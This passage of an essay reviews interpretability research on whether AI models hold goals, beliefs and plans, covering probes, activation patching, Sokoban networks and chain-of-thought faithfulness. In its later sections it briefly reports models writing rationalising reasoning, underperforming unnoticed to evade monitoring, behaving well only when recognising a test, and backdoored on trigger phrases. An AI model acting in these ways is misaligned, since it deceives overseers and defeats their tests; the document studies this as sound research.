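The maps taken before reasoning were right about roughly 70% of squares. They nearly always marked the true goal as a goal, but often marked its neighbours too. Even on the largest grids, the square rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one. A linear probe scored only 39.1% on grids where the main probe, a small neural network, scored 75.7%. The information was therefore present in the model's activity, but perhaps not in a form the model could use.

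A move that is not optimal on the real grid may be optimal on the map the model is working from. On average, 57.9% of the model's non-optimal moves were optimal on the map decoded from the model. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

Their other figures support this less well. On the largest grids, the averages imply that about 13% of moves were optimal only on the decoded map and about 13% only on the real grid. On the smallest grids, the figures were about 1% and 9%. If the model acted on the decoded map, that map should predict its moves better than the real grid does wherever the two disagree, but it doesn't. The model may have a more accurate map that the probe decodes imperfectly. When the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the figure and the goal, the decoded maps did account for more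 moves than the real grid. But a longer list of candidates makes more moves count as optimal, so random moves would probably score higher too.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get five right about 0.1% of the time, but this is too easy a standard because routes often run straight. If the figure continued in the same direction after 65% of its moves, a probe that could predict only the first move, and repeated it, would get five right 7.4% of the time (0.415 × 0.65⁴). A fair comparison would need a control that repeats the predicted first move.

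### From decoding to use

A probe can read information that the model may not use to choose its moves. To test whether the model uses it, Arghal and colleagues paired small grids that differed only in the position of the figure or the goal and that called for different moves. They copied the model's internal activity from its run on one grid into its run on the other, a procedure called *activation patching*. If the copied activity held the position that the model uses to choose its move, the move should have changed.

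Copying activity between grids at a single depth did not change the move in any of 456 attempts, which may be because the model spreads the information over many depths. Copying at every depth at once always changed the move, but this is close to showing the model the other grid, and we already knew that its moves depend on the grid. The researchers also checked copying between grids that called for the same move, and the move stayed the same in all 144 cases. So far, a probe can read maps and plans in the model, but nobody has shown that they guide its moves.

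Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* found the same gap in other models between the information probes can read and the information a model uses. They had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families complete rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, probes could read the coming rhyme in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information when it wrote the next line. The probe results alone would have suggested that all three families planned the rhyme.

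### Plans in a box-pushing network

The best causal evidence comes from smaller networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by a model-free method and had no built-in model of what its moves lead to. They say a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

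For each square, linear probes on the network's activations predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which side, and whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already done much of the predicting. The decoded directions usually joined up into paths from boxes to targets. The network's plans became more accurate when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which the network drops a short, blocked route for a longer one that works.

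To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random patterns of similar strength.

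| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | With random patterns | Box takes the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers supplied only the first step of the long route. The network completed the route and still got the boxes onto the targets. It reached the same end by a different means, which is the kind of flexibility Hurley asks for.

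Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for each square of the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number on a square means roughly that a box or the player will leave that square in a certain direction. The researchers erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step, leaving only what the network could recompute from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the gap.

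They also overwrote channels to make the network take a different action. This worked 88.1% of the time with the channels for box and player movement, and 99.7% with a group of channels that carries only the next action. The higher figure is weaker evidence of planning, because changing the last signal before an action would also change what a system does if it acts only from habit. A tester should therefore intervene on information about later moves.

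The network builds a path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase part of it, which lets another path form. Based on this account, Taufeeque and colleagues made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. This let the network solve a 40 by 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. A change based on a wrong account of the mechanism would have been unlikely to work.

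These networks come close to having a goal in the causal sense, because their moves are caused by activity that represents a way of getting boxes to targets. However, the interventions changed the route but not the targets. A more direct test of the goal would change the network's representation of where a target is and check whether the network pushes boxes to the new location.

### Planning ahead in language models

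Lindsey and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They broke the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that tend to occur with a recognisable concept. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares these findings with results from other models.

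When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and chose earlier words to fit. When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a different line that ended in "green". In 25 other poems, adding a planned word this way made the line end with it 70% of the time. When they tried the change at different positions in one couplet, it worked only at the line break. So the feature affected the whole line from the point where the model seems to settle on an ending, rather than just making a word more likely at any position.

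Features representing a planned rhyme appeared in only about half of the poems examined, either because the method misses some or because the model doesn't always plan. The plan also concerns only the model's own text. Choosing a rhyme before writing toward it is part of what we mean by pursuing an outcome, but it doesn't show that the model would keep pursuing an outcome in the world if circumstances changed.

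The same work gives causal evidence of inference. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised the link between the two cities, or worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled its capital. When the researchers replaced the activity representing Texas with activity representing California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model was therefore combining two pieces of information, as Cherniak's condition on inference requires, though a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin was also active. A behavioural test can't easily distinguish the inference from the shortcut, since both give the right answer.

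### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. These suit a minimal approach because each is a matter of degree, so a state can meet them well enough without meeting them perfectly.

*Accuracy* means that the readings should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why a model succeeds, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence, but found this too hard to test. That standard would in principle be better for testing goal-directed reasoning, because whether an action is apparently appropriate depends on the agent's own beliefs, true or not. Herrmann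 and Levinstein plan to look for systematic false beliefs once a method works on true ones.

A probe can easily be accurate by accident. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements without negations, and the probes seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that merely correlated with truth in the original statements.

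Testing for *coherence* would have caught this, because it requires readings to be logically consistent with one another and to stay the same when a statement is reworded. Coherence isn't enough alone either, since "most Westerners believe this" is almost as coherent a property as "this is true". *Uniformity* requires one way of reading to work across subjects, from cities to numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for the observer's convenience, and that a model might track truth in a piecemeal way.

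*Use* requires that the model rely on the state when it produces its output. In their example, a model whose goal is to stay dry should take an umbrella instead of a newspaper. If a researcher shifts the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false and the model then takes the newspaper, that is evidence of use. But a belief's effect on the output depends on the model's goal, since an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would say quite different things. Testing for use therefore requires some hypothesis about the goal.

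The table applies the standards to the maps that Arghal and colleagues decoded.

| Standard | How the decoded map does |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fair. About 70% of squares are right, and the goal is roughly in place |
| Coherence | Doubtful. Several squares often count as the goal, although there is only one |
| Uniformity | One probe works for all five sizes of grid, but less well after the model has reasoned |
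| Use | Not shown. Changing the activity at one depth never changed the move |

The plans in the Sokoban networks meet the use criterion much better. They can't fully meet the uniformity criterion, because the networks only play Sokoban.

### The written chain of thought

A chain of thought is text that the model produces and then reads, rather than behaviour in the environment or internal activity. Because the model reads it, the text can be part of the process that leads to an action, but it can also be an explanation made to fit an action already chosen.

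Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a small example of the second kind. Asked for 36 + 59, it answered 95, and when asked how, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But internally, one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out that the last digit must be 5. The explanation described how people add, which the model could have learned from its training text.

That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning written beforehand can mislead too. *What's the plan?* cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, in which models nudged toward a wrong answer often wrote chains of thought that rationalised it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found the same in newer reasoning models. In such cases the model must have represented the answer before it wrote the argument for it.

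A tester can measure how often this happens on the grid. Suppose there are two equally short routes, and the model takes the upper one in 30 of 100 runs. The tester adds a note that an earlier player went that way, and the model now takes the upper route in 70 of 100. Apart from sampling error, the note made the difference in at least 40 runs. If only ten chains of thought mention the note, then at least 30 of those 40 left out what drove the choice. (These figures are invented.)

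A chain of thought can still be useful evidence about inference. In the tests with hidden squares, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step and hardly ever mentioned earlier moves, which fits its habit of returning to dead ends. The probes also suggest that the reasoning helped determine the move. The model's first move was readable 41.5% of the time before it reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards, as one would expect if it often chose a move while writing. A tester could check this directly by cutting the reasoning short at different points and asking for a move. If the move is nearly always the same without the reasoning, the written steps probably didn't produce it.

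Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025 that chains of thought were a sound basis for labelling the behaviour of models at the time, but might not remain so. OpenAI's 2026 finding that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being noticed when pushed to evade monitoring somewhat supports their doubt. A plan in the chain of thought is a good reason to look further, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model had no plan. This evidence is even weaker if the model can do the task without writing anything down.

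### If behaviour is already well predicted

An interpretationist may reply that internal evidence is unnecessary if attributing a goal already predicts the system's behaviour well enough. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that many accounts of belief require no internal representation, and that people explained one another by beliefs and desires long before anyone could study a brain. They look inside language models because the models offer less behaviour to study than people do, and their workings are much easier to access. The first reason has weakened since 2024. Agents now act over many steps, and Smolin and Wilder predicted models' answers to hypothetical bets from the probabilities the models stated, although the bets could not carry real payoffs.

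Internal evidence is useful to interpretationists on their own terms, because they also need to predict behaviour that nobody has yet seen, and it can help them do so. Past behaviour can't show which model of the disease Bellot and colleagues' medical AI has, so it can't show how the AI will treat the new patients. The AI's internal activity might show both. The same goes for a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

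The objection still applies to systems that would behave identically in every possible situation, such as a planner and a stored table of the kind Block described. Looking inside would tell them apart but would not improve predictions of their behavior, and no experiment can settle which sense of "genuine" the tester should use.

Internal evidence also depends on behavioural evidence. Bush and colleagues could train their probes only because they could watch what the network later did and label the squares accordingly. Goals are harder to label. Smith and colleagues argue that a detector for strategic deception needs examples known to be deceptive, and that we lack them because labelling an example already requires knowing what the model believes and wants. Training a model to deceive doesn't solve the problem, since the result may be a reflex. They mention models trained to misbehave whenever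 a certain phrase appears, which follow-up work suggests are acting by reflex. Before using a network trained to reach the marked square to calibrate a probe for that goal, a tester has to show that the network has the goal, by changing the door, the key and the value of the square.
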